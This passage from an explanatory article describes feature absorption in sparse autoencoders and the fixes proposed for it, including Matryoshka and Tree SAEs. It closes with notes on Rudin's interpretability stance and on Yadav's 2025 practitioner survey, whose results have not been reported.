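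The cause is the penalty on using many latents. The word "short" always starts with S, so representing the word and its first letter separately takes two latents, while a single latent meaning "short, and therefore starts with S" reconstructs the activations just as well. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then made one feature, present in 5% of cases, occur only alongside another that was present in 25%. Representing this pair with separate latents uses an average of 0.30 latents per case, and absorption reduces that to 0.25. The autoencoder learned absorption, which leaves the general latent inactive in a fifth of the cases where it should be active.

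They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including some they had trained on two other models. Larger and sparser autoencoders had more of it, so making them bigger doesn't solve the problem. The true rate is probably higher than they measured, because they counted only cases where the main latent was completely inactive and a single other latent had clearly taken over.

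Finding the first letter of a word doesn't require an autoencoder, but the same failure could matter a great deal in other uses. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read application letters, and an auditor watches a latent for "mentions a disability" to check that disability doesn't affect decisions. If a latent for "wheelchair" has absorbed the concept, the auditor will miss the applicants who mention a wheelchair. Absorption does less harm when researchers are only looking for ideas, as Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith were when they searched for biases in AI graders, because a gap in a latent doesn't invalidate the biases they did find.

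### Attempts to fix absorption

The leading remedy so far is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025 and named after Russian nesting dolls. It has to rebuild the activations several times, first with a small set of latents and then with larger sets that contain the smaller ones. The small set has room for a "starts with S" latent but probably not for a "short" latent. If the "starts with S" latent is inactive for "short", the small set can't rebuild that word's activations properly, so training discourages that inactivity.

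The method works fairly well. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), tests on Gemma-2-2B showed substantially less absorption than with other designs, though the method needed some extra computation. But it does not guarantee that two training runs will find the same useful features, which makes it harder to treat the latents as the model's real concepts.

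Two papers from 2026 identify further gaps. *Tree SAE* points out that earlier designs of this kind, including Matryoshka, do not show which latents belong together, so a researcher can't look up that "short" falls under "starts with S". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* reports that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce the "hard" form of absorption, in which a latent is wrongly inactive, but are still prone to a "soft" form that can't be detected just by checking whether a latent is active. The paper suggests that fixing both might mean rethinking the demand for sparsity. This agrees with Chanin and colleagues, who had described absorption at the workshop as a more fundamental problem than a poor choice of settings. The field still treats the subject as important, and the longer version of their paper was a talk at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025.

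Rudin's side has not changed its position either. The full title of AIhub's August 2026 interview with her, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, includes the phrase "why we don't need black boxes". A Rashomon set is the many almost equally accurate models she described in her 2021 seminar for the initiative.

### The 2025 survey and later workshops

On 7 February 2025, less than two months after the workshop, Yadav posted a link on Bluesky to a short form, "Explainable and Interpretable AI: State of the Art Survey", for researchers and practitioners. Its questions were about one specific project in which the respondent had used an explainability method, and the answers were to be made anonymous. She wrote "we're conducting a survey" but did not name the others involved.

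None of the papers listed on Yadav's homepage, which include work from 2026, reports the results. Published results would have been useful on the workshop's central question, because arguments about which methods people should use seldom come with data on which ones they do use. But the design would have limited them, because people who answer a call on social media are not a representative sample, and a form about projects that used such a method can't show how many projects use none.

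Her homepage also doesn't mention any later workshop that she helped organize. Its news items stop in May 2025, so it is weak evidence about anything after that.
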